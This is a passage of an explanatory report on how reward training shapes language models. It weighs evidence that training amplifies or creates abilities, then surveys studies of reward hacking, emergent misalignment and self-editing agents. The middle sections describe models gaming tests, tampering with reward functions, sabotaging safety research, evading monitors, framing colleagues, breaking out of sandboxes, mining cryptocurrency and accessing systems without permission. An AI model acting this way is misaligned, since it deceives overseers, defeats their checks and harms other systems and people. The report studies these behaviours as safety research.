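where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct answer. If a model gets 2 of 10 attempts right and k is 3, there are 120 possible sets of three and 56 of them contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting p = 2/10 straight into the first formula gives 49%, and on average that shortcut comes out too low. Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced the estimator in *Evaluating Large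 Language Models Trained on Code* (2021).

A model can improve at pass@1 and get worse at pass@64. Here is an invented test with two problems:

| Model | Success rate, problem A | Success rate, problem B | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 6% | 18% | 55% | 99% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

Training has made the model much more reliable on A, but the model has lost the ability to do B. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the falls that other researchers have seen at large k to this effect, in which training pushes some success rates towards certainty and others towards zero.

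### The case for amplification

The best-known evidence that reward training only amplifies abilities the starting model already has comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared starting models with reward-trained versions of them on mathematics, programming and questions about images, using tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

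With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck after faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest questions that each model had answered correctly in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each model had 25 such questions. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23. They also measured how likely the starting model was to write the trained model's solutions, and concluded that it could already produce them.

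This is roughly what one should expect, since GRPO provides no learning signal when every answer in a group fails, so a model learns least from the problems furthest beyond its ability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy on five models. Ordinary reward training lowered their average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. The remedy used three rounds, each of which showed the model worked solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of its ability and then applied reward training. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models. The worked solutions seem to have introduced the new ability, which reward training then made reliable.

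Amplification can still produce behaviour that looks new. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model to do arithmetic in a disguised number system, either by working forwards from the start of a problem or backwards from the end. Each method suits different problems. A model that had learned both chose between them at random and got about 80% of easy problems right. Reward training on harder problems taught it to match the method to the problem, and its accuracy rose to at least 95%. Models that had learned only one method levelled off at about 50% or 60% on the harder problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method emerge in any run. The model learned to match methods to problems without being told how, but it did so using two methods that were already common in its behaviour.

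### How large is the starting model's support?

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) define effective support as the set of questions that a model has more than a chosen chance, ε, of answering correctly. That chance can't be observed directly, so they also define empirical support as the set of questions the model answers correctly at least once in n attempts. Training can add questions to this set or remove them.

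*The Invisible Leash?* applied the idea to ProRL, a training recipe that Liu, Diao and colleagues had published in 2025 as evidence that reward training creates new behaviour. ProRL trains for much longer than usual and takes several steps to keep the policy from becoming too uniform. Its designers reported that the trained model could solve problems the starting model failed even with extensive sampling. Four of them also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash?*, which gave both models between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question on most of the tests. Out of roughly 3,400 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model had never answered correctly, but it failed every attempt at 175 others that the starting model had solved.

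ProRL's results on individual tasks partly support both sides. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the starting model reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt, against the starting model's 4%, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% against 40%. On three other tasks, including boxnet, the first version of the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues show. Some of the gains and losses must be luck, because a model that solves a question about once in n attempts may or may not solve it in a particular set of n. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so prolonged training does seem to add a few abilities while removing access to a larger number.

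Some of the solutions that a model seems to lose during reward training may still be in it, but the model may have become too consistent to produce them at ordinary sampling settings. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that sampling the trained model with more randomness offset some of the narrowing seen when models get many attempts at each problem. The results also differed by model size. On AIME, a competition mathematics test, the 7-billion-parameter starting model overtook its trained version as the number of attempts grew, but the 32-billion-parameter starting model never did.

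### The case for creation

Much of the evidence for amplification comes from problems that the starting model could already nearly solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model got wrong before training, when it always chose the most likely next word, but got right afterwards. The starting model solved each of them within 64 random attempts. But 23.5% of its attempts were correct, so there was little left for training to add.

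*KARL*, a system that Databricks built to answer questions by searching documents, is a more demanding case because each attempt can involve dozens of searches. *KARL* (2026) uses max@k, the best score among k attempts, because many of the system's answers are reports that earn partial credit. After three rounds of training on biomedical questions, the best of two attempts by the trained model scored higher than the best of 16 by the starting model. Another version, trained on a different kind of search question, solved 37.2% of the questions that the starting model had failed all 16 times. It solved each of these at least once in 16 attempts, although the designers had removed all the questions that the starting model had failed from its training data.

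These are large improvements, but 16 attempts are too few to settle the question. The crossings that Yue and colleagues found often came after more attempts than that. A model that answers a question correctly 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing 16 times in a row. If it then makes 16 more attempts, it has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. Some of the 37.2% would therefore have moved without any training. *KARL* shows that reward training can greatly improve a search agent, but not whether it does so by creating new behaviour or by bringing out what the starting model could already do.

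Experiments with artificial tasks give researchers more control. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a skill as the ability to predict what a function such as "reverse the string" does to a given string. The model first learned individual functions. Reward training on pairs of functions then taught it to handle pairs it had never seen, and chains of more than two. This ability carried over to a different task as long as the model already knew that task's basic skills. Training the model to predict the next word on the same data had none of these effects. In a post about the work, the researchers add that reward training on single functions made the model better at those functions but did not teach it to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on combined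 tasks improved the separate skills, but training on the separate skills did not reliably improve performance on combined tasks.

Wang and colleagues reach a different result, starting from simple arithmetic. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, it solves the whole problem 16.8% of the time. The researchers trained models only on single operations in four invented algebraic systems, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that the starting models had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight. These models presumably already knew how to chain steps together but often got individual steps wrong, whereas Yuan and colleagues' model could do the steps but not chain them.

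Whether this counts as creating new behaviour depends on how many attempts the starting model is allowed. A model that solves a problem on 0.24% of attempts will usually fail to solve it in 128 attempts, but has a 91% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, its chance of completing the task is about one in 29 billion, too low for any feasible amount of sampling to find a solution. Training that raised the success rate at each step to 99% would raise that chance to 82%. Modest improvements at each step can therefore turn a long behaviour that the model would almost never produce into one it produces often.

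### A study in which every step is open to inspection

Nobody knows exactly what a large language model was trained on before reward training. To avoid this problem, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) invented a small language for *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. Its grammar has 20 letters, each of which can expand into certain strings, and those strings can contract back into the letter. They trained a small network from scratch on chains of single steps chosen at random, with contractions given four times their normal weight. The chains had no goal and never combined two steps into one.

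In reward training, the network had to contract a long string back to the single letter that had generated it. The reward was 1 if the network wrote its steps in the right format, started each step where the last had ended, and finished on the correct letter, and 0 otherwise. The reward did not depend on whether the steps obeyed the grammar, so an answer with illegal steps could still earn a 1. The network had a limit of 256 tokens, the short chunks of text that a language model writes one at a time. If the network takes one step at a time, level 1 problems fit within this limit, level 2 problems exceed it by one step, level 3 problems exceed it by two, and so on up to level 5. Training used levels 1 to 3, and the test used new problems from levels 1 to 5.

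The researchers first measured how far the starting network could get by trying repeatedly, with 16 problems at each level:

| Attempts per problem | All levels | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.25% | 50% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 13.75% | 50% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 17.5% | 62.5% | 18.75% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |

Before reward training, the network failed all 16,384 attempts at each of levels 4 and 5. Afterwards, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts.

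The network did this by inventing shortcuts. Suppose the grammar allows ae to contract to c, and bc to contract to a. The string bae then takes two steps to become a, by way of bc. The trained network learned to write bae → a directly, which the researchers call a macro. It also learned parallel contractions, which shorten two separate parts of a string at once. Early in training, the network mostly got better at single steps and showed little sign of either shortcut. Macros began to spread at around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500, and parallel contractions came later still. By the end, most of the macros in its answers had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so the network was reusing shortcuts it had built up.

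Abdulsalam and colleagues compared this with rejection fine-tuning, which samples answers to the same problems, throws away the failures and trains the network to imitate the successes. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off. It also tried plenty of shortcuts, but most of them were illegal. The difference probably lies in how each method treats failures. In a group of G answers of which n succeed, let k⁺ be the number of successes that contain a certain kind of step and k⁻ the number of failures that contain it. GRPO makes that kind of step more or less common according to the sign of

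k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n).

Suppose a group has two right answers and two wrong ones, and the same illegal step appears in one of the right answers and both of the wrong ones. The expression is then 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so GRPO makes the step rarer. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the right answers, so it reinforces the illegal step along with everything else in the right answer that contains it. But if an illegal step had reliably led to the right letter, it would have been more common in right answers than in wrong ones, and GRPO would have reinforced it as readily as a legal macro.

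The data used to train the network before reward training also mattered. When the researchers made contractions rarer in that data, macros and parallel contractions never became established. Raising the number of contractions again but scattering them, so that fewer were consecutive, did not help much. The network needed training on consecutive contractions, not just enough contractions overall.

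A network that works with arbitrary letters might memorise its shortcuts as strings. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model with 4 billion parameters, on simplifying logic circuits. They disguised the gates' names and taught the model to remove one gate at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the token limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After reward training, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at the four harder levels within 16 attempts, and every solution used at least one valid macro.

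The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model could not have memorised these macros word for word. It also correctly applied one simplification that training had never required, X or (Y xor Y) → X, on 7 of the 9 circuits where it was relevant. It never applied another, (X and Y) or X → X, in 11 opportunities. Like the simplifications the model had learned, the first relies on spotting a part of the circuit that always has the same value, while the second works differently.

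These tasks are small and artificial, and sampling cannot prove that a probability is zero. A problem with no success in 1,024 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 0.3%. But the study is good evidence for the strong reading of unspecified behaviour, because the researchers knew exactly what the network had learned from and could check how it reached each answer. It also shows how training gets past the limit that Yue and colleagues describe. An update can reinforce only what the current policy produces, but that policy soon differs from the starting model. Each shortcut first had to occur by chance. After training had made some shortcuts common, the network could produce whole solutions that it would almost never have reached at the start.

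### When training amplifies and when it creates

The two sides were largely studying different situations. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the effect of reward training depends on whether the starting model produces complete solutions often enough to be sampled, and whether it has the separate skills a solution needs. If both are true, training amplifies what the model can already do. If the model has the skills but rarely combines them, training may create a new combination, as long as at least a few complete solutions turn up. If it lacks the skills, reward alone will probably achieve nothing.

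Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one F and one G, and the model earned the reward only if every intermediate result was right. The results below are for Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters.

| What the model learned before reward training | pass@1 before | pass@64 before | pass@1 after |
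|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G, then 100 examples of combinations | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% |
| F and G, then 300 examples of combinations | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% |

In the second row, the model could carry out F and G almost perfectly but learned nothing from reward, because it never combined them correctly. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports the same problem with chains of four string functions. Accuracy stayed below 3% with reward training alone, whereas a model that had first seen worked examples of combined functions started reward training at 40% and reached about 50%. Yuan and colleagues presumably avoided the problem by rewarding chains of only two functions, which a model can occasionally get right by chance.

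Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, arrive at a similar division from theory. Designers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, with a strength β. The best policy under that penalty gives an answer y the probability

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β),

where p₀(y) is its probability under the starting model and R(y) is its reward. They call this a free-energy account because physicists use the same expression to describe how a system spreads itself over states of different energy. The formula multiplies the starting probabilities and cannot raise any of them from zero. It also implies that a rare answer overtakes a common one when its extra reward, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of how many times rarer it was. Suppose an answer is 10,000 times rarer than its rival and earns 1 point more. With β =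 0.2 it ends up with about 1.5% of their combined probability, and with β = 0.1 it has 69%. A sudden change in behaviour can therefore be pure amplification.

The formula describes the end point of training, and a real run reaches it only if it samples the rare answer during training. Li and Liu distinguish rare answers that turn up in a large sample from those that lie behind a "barrier" of unlikely intermediate steps. They think crossing a barrier usually takes something besides reward, such as a search procedure, outside tools or credit for partial progress. The rewrite-grammar study does not fit this view neatly, because it used ordinary sampling and rewarded only the final result. But its training set included easier problems, which let the network earn reward while it was still developing the shortcuts that the harder ones required.

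### What sampling the starting model can miss

Much of the effect of reward training is to amplify what the starting model already does, so sampling that model heavily can show what training might make common. But such a sample can easily miss rare behaviour. One of Qu's other models, Gemma-3-1B, produced no correct combination in 9,600 attempts at test problems, yet after reward training it got 47.6% of them right on the first attempt. Qu then checked the training problems and found that the starting model had solved 6 of 2,000 when given 64 attempts at each. If those were its only successes, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts, and at that rate a sample of 9,600 would probably contain none. Designers therefore need to sample on the problems that the model will train on, and to draw about as many samples as training will generate.

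Behaviour that combines existing skills in a new way may not appear in any sample of feasible size. Designers can test for each skill separately, but those tests don't show how the skills will be combined, and the possible combinations soon become too many to examine. For example, 20 skills can form 3.2 million sequences of five. Separate tests can also miss skills that a model has. Some of Qu's models had seen G only as part of combinations, and they used it correctly there but almost always failed when tested on G alone.

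Nearly all of this evidence concerns correct answers to problems, because those are easy to mark. But reward reinforces a successful cheat just as it does an honest solution, so the same reasoning should apply to unwanted behaviour. A coding agent that can find, read and edit program files has all the skills it needs to tamper with its own tests. Designers want it to have those skills, so they cannot prevent tampering by removing them. They can, however, repeat the sampling during training. In the rewrite-grammar study, the starting network had no complete solutions at levels 4 and 5 that could have revealed the macros, but anyone who read the network's answers after iteration 5,000 would have seen the macros spreading.

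## What unplanned behaviours has reward training produced in language models?

In early 2026, several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their answers. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts OpenAI's explanation. The company had built a scoring model to reward a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to score answers that mentioned such creatures higher than similar answers that didn't, so training made these mentions more common. OpenAI then used some of the resulting answers to train newer models, which picked up the habit too.

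Most of the other unplanned behaviours researchers have studied are kinds of cheating, and it is often hard to tell whether reward training caused them. The model may instead have picked them up from the human text or example answers it learned from first. The best evidence comes from comparing one model before and after reward training, preferably alongside a copy that had the same training without the chance to cheat. Comparisons between different finished models are weaker evidence because the models differ in many ways. The weakest evidence is an incident whose only link to reward training is that the model had been through it.

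Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026, during reward training of a model called Claude Mythos Preview, researchers noticed it writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The habit had spread from other training tasks that did mention one. The model also kept earning a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version that had not yet learned to do this, and changed the tasks before continuing. Because the two versions differed only by those three days of reward training, there is little doubt that the training caused the behaviour.

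### How cheating on code spread to other misconduct

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which tested whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks also starts to misbehave elsewhere. They took a model that had learned only from text and told it about some ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through documents written to resemble ordinary training text. They then gave it reward training on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training process, where those cheats worked, and tested it in situations unrelated to programming contests or test scores.

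IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* reports that misconduct rose sharply on all of these tests when the model learned to cheat. The model sabotaged safety research, disrupted monitoring, cooperated with hackers and framed colleagues. When researchers asked about its goals, it gave a friendly answer, but its private reasoning described its real goal as maximising reward. Nobody had trained or instructed it to do any of this. According to Rogero, further training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

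The researchers also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model could still cheat, but its cheating led to much less misconduct elsewhere. Strict instructions against cheating made sabotage and lying more likely, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. A plausible reason is that rewarding a cheat also rewards disobedience when the instructions forbid cheating, but not when they allow it. Rogero cautions that researchers don't fully understand why the method works and that later tests have found gaps in it.

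Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) with four open models: Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. The tasks were programming problems so hard that a strong commercial model solved only about 5% of them, but any of three tricks would make a wrong program pass the tests. Passing earned four times as much reward as laying out the reasoning in the right format.

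In one version of the experiment, the instructions described the tricks and told the models not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most training settings. In another version, the instructions didn't mention the tricks, but the models first learned about them from about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts. Both Olmo models learned to cheat in this version, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table shows how often the Olmo models misbehaved afterwards, with two runs for each model.

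| Model and run | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor | Average over six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

Most of the misconduct came from one test, in which the model could blame a colleague. Golechha and colleagues list rates of 1.5% to 7.5% for two further tests. These rates account for the whole average in each run, so the remaining two tests must have produced almost no misconduct. The misconduct was much less evenly spread than in Anthropic's result, where it rose on every test.

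The replication included a control that had the same reward training with the tricks disabled. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model misbehaved significantly more than its control. The smaller Olmo model's first run had the highest rates of misconduct, but its control had also drifted towards misconduct, so the effect of cheating was less clear. The invented articles made two of the four models misbehave more even before reward training, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen. In a third version, which accidentally combined the articles with the instructions, the largest model misbehaved significantly less after reward training. Golechha and colleagues' results therefore support the claim that learning to cheat can lead to other misconduct, but the effect was smaller and less consistent in their models.

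They also found that when training included a strong penalty for drifting away from the starting model, a model was more likely to cheat while its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Anyone who looks for cheating by reading a model's reasoning would miss these cases.

Reward training on tasks with loopholes doesn't always lead to much cheating. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers could not produce high rates of cheating in any training run they could feasibly study. Many of the apparent cheats they saw were genuine attempts at the task, with bugs that the tests missed.

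### What happens when most of the tasks are exploitable

In 2026, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on flawed tasks. Researchers chose 80 environments, each a set of tasks with its tools and scoring, from Anthropic's real training process. In each environment, either a model had already cheated during a real run or a review had found that one could.

The resulting model strongly pursued high scores, even through potentially harmful actions. In simulated exercises, it broke out of its permitted area and attacked other computers. It also tampered with its own reward function, gave advice about biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. These actions harmed no real systems, because another language model made up their results. Anthropic then ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several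 models available to the public, none of which misbehaved to the same degree.

The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the extra training caused the change. But that training was extreme, since all 80 environments were exploitable. When Anthropic reviewed its normal training environments in April 2026, it flagged just over 10% of them, and some of those had other faults, such as tasks that didn't work. A few loopholes among many sound tasks would probably affect a model much less. Anthropic does not think that cheating in training is the only cause of misconduct in its models.

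A model can cheat without thinking about reward, for example by learning by rote to skip any difficult test. Reward-seeking is a broader tendency, in which the model works out what its grader will reward and acts accordingly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example from OpenAI. A user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data seemed to show that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

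To measure this tendency, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of the same model and trained them on opposite sets of invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style and that another party, such as the user, prefers the alternative. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and computed

grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate of the style when the other party prefers it.

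If the first copy used the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Using two copies matters because a single set of documents might make a coding style more common just by mentioning it often.

The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one reward-training run. The gap grew from the early versions to the late ones. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed close to zero throughout. Reward training had therefore made the model more sensitive to graders specifically, not to authority in general. In two honesty tests, the late version's willingness to break a promise or falsify a log also depended much more than the early version's on what it believed the grader would reward.

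To check the method, Højmark and colleagues compared an ordinary GPT-OSS model with a copy that another group had trained to cheat. On one coding style, the average gap was 33 points for the ordinary model and 86 for the copy trained to cheat. The o3 run had no safety training, so its results may overstate how much a released model would favour its grader.

### Comparing finished models

When nobody outside a company can obtain earlier versions of a model, researchers sometimes compare closely related models instead. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on realistic computer tasks that they could solve honestly or by taking shortcuts. In one task, an agent had to find certain entries in a large log file, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 instead found a file containing the grader's answers and copied them in two steps.

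Two of the 13 models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share the same architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reward. Each model attempted about 180 tasks. V3 cheated on roughly 1 of them (0.6%) and R1-Zero on roughly 25 (13.9%). The difference is too large to be luck, but everything DeepSeek did after the initial training could have contributed to it, so Thaman presents it as an association, not as proof that reward was the cause.

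In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) examined how cheating varies with project size. They gave coding agents 30 projects, ranging from a file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, which the written specification also required. The score is the gap between the two pass rates, so an agent that passed 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones would score 35 points.

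Nearly every agent did very well on the visible tests, but the gap grew with the size of the project. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code. The largest gap was 21 points on projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. Project size explains only about a fifth of the variation, however. Stronger models had smaller gaps.

Zhao and colleagues also varied how much the system searched for a higher score. A search program repeatedly prompted an agent for revisions and selected which version to develop next, usually by its score on the visible tests. More search did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and in several settings it made the worst cases worse. In one run, an agent wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version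 replaced the compiler with a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests. The search program selected this version, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Such blatant cheating was rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and never made them work together, as in one database program that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, although much of it looks more like unfinished work. When they added visible tests for combinations of features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database project but rose by 25 points on the compiler project. Their experiments did not change any model's parameters, so they show that choosing work by its test score can favour cheating even without further training. They do not show how much of the cheating came from the models'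 earlier reward training.

### Is frequent cheating inevitable?

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for current models across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%. The seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI or Anthropic. At the high end, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

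Højmark and colleagues write that every leading AI company is expanding its use of reward training. If so, the models with low cheating rates have presumably had plenty of it, and frequent cheating is not inevitable. Some difference in what the developers do must matter a great deal. They may remove more loopholes from the training tasks or train against cheating directly, but comparing finished models cannot distinguish between these explanations. Thaman found that closing the loopholes in a task cut the cheating rate by 88% without making the models any less successful at the tasks.

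A cheating rate of 0.8% is still a problem for an agent that works all day. If the agent has 100 opportunities to cheat and takes each one independently with a probability of 0.8%, the chance that it cheats at least once is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. At a rate of 4.1%, the chance is over 98%. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan recommends aiming for a rate "very close to 0%".

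Low rates may also depend on the test. In Thaman's experiments, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, where honest solutions were harder to find. A reward-seeking model could also behave well in a safety test because it expects good behaviour to be rewarded there. Measured rates can also be too low because some cheating goes unnoticed. UK AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reads the agents' records may miss some cases.

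### The ROME incident

ROME, a coding agent that a team at Alibaba trained partly by reward, used computing power meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, among other things. The task instructions did not include this, and the tasks did not require it. The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), says the activity was discovered after a firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. The engineers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred over multiple runs, and their timing matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent's logs showed that it had started the activity itself.

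The incident is good evidence that an agent can do something harmful that nobody requested, but much weaker evidence that reward training was responsible. *Let It Flow* describes the behaviour as a side effect of using tools under reward training. However, it does not compare ROME with the model before reward training, or show that the behaviour became more common during training or earned any reward. Mining cryptocurrency does not help a program pass its tests, so the update rule would not consistently reinforce it.

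ROME might instead have picked up the behaviour before reward training. It had already learned from ordinary text, through its underlying model, and from about 300 billion tokens of synthetic records of agents at work, which other language models had produced. A large number of attempts could then have exposed the behaviour, even if reward training never made it more likely. To find the cause, the team could have given the same tasks to versions of the model saved before and during reward training, and counted how often each one misbehaved.

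Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that year that their models had gained access to outside computer systems without permission. Both companies pointed to their reward-training environments as a source of the problem. Anthropic's cases happened in cybersecurity exercises that a contractor had connected to the internet by mistake. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they tended to explain away evidence that they were not.

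Anthropic later searched its models' training for the origin of this biased reasoning and found no single cause. The reasoning appeared in records of reward training but did not become more common as training progressed, which suggests that the tasks were not directly rewarding it. The biased reasoning became less common when researchers added reward-training tasks designed to teach good conduct.

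## What happens when an agent rewrites its own code, memory or tools?

So far, training has changed agents by adjusting their parameters with a rule that people wrote. An agent that can edit files, save notes or write its own tools can also change its later behaviour without further training. A person or program then has to decide which edits to keep. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an early case, Douglas Lenat's 1980s program EURISKO. It could rewrite its own problem-solving rules, but it relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and discard unproductive rules. To keep improving without such help, a system needs an automatic way to judge its edits.

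### Self-editing as one more action

*On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1994) proposed such a system, a learner that runs a program one instruction at a time. Each slot in the program has a probability for every instruction that could go there, and the learner picks one at random according to those probabilities. Together, the probabilities for all the slots are the learner's policy. At the start, all instructions are equally likely.

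Most instructions do things like add two numbers, jump to another slot or act on the outside world. Two others change the lists of probabilities: one raises the probability of a chosen instruction in a chosen slot, and the other lowers it. For example, a single edit can raise an instruction's probability from 10% to 55% by halving the remaining 90%. The learner picks these editing instructions like any others, and their probabilities are in the lists too, so an edit can change how often the learner edits itself and what its later edits do. No probability can fall below a small minimum, so no instruction disappears.

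Turing had compared a machine's update rule to a constitution that stays the same while the legislation beneath it changes. In Schmidhuber's learner, most of the update rule is open to amendment, and only the procedure for judging edits is beyond the learner's reach. Ren and colleagues call this procedure the success-story algorithm. It works as follows:

1. When an edit begins, the system saves a checkpoint with the time, the total reward so far and the probabilities that the edit is about to replace. One edit may contain many changes, and it ends when the learner runs a special instruction.
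2. After every later instruction, the system works out the reward per unit of time since the newest surviving edit began. It waits if another edit is still in progress.
3. It compares this rate with the rate since the previous surviving edit began. If there is no earlier edit, it uses the rate over the learner's whole life.
4. If the newest edit's rate is not higher, the system restores the old probabilities and repeats the comparison for the edit before it.

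In symbols, suppose that the surviving edits began at times t₁ < t₂ < … < tₖ and that R(t) is the total reward by time t. The algorithm keeps undoing edits until

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < … < (R(t) − R(tₖ))/(t − tₖ).

Each surviving edit must therefore have been followed by faster reward than all the surviving edits before it.

Suppose the robot vacuum learns in this way. It begins edit A at minute 100, when it has collected 20 grams of dust, and edit B at minute 200, when it has collected 50 grams. The last three columns give grams per minute.

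| Minute | Total dust | Rate since the start | Rate since A | Rate since B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 g | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 120 g | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 467 | 130 g | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

At minutes 300 and 400 the rates rise from left to right, so the system keeps both edits. By minute 467 the rate since B has dropped to the rate since A, so the system undoes B and restores the probabilities that B replaced. It keeps A because the rate since A, 0.30, is still higher than 0.28.

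B may have been a good edit. If the family went out at minute 300, less dust would have fallen whatever the robot did. Schmidhuber accepted this weakness. The learner cannot repeat the same period without the edit, so it can never prove that the edit caused a change in reward. For the same reason, a useless edit can survive if a lucky spell follows it and a later edit then raises the rate.

The learner can delay the evaluation of an edit by leaving it unfinished. This is sometimes sensible, because the reward may arrive late or two changes may help only in combination. But all the time spent on learning counts in the evaluation, so an edit that wastes time tends to compare badly.

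The comparison uses only reward and time. If an edit made the robot tip over flowerpots, soil would reach the bin faster than dust had, and the system would keep the edit. Even if the system later undid the edit, that would restore only the robot's earlier probabilities, and the soil would not go back in the pots.

### Systems that propose, run, score and keep

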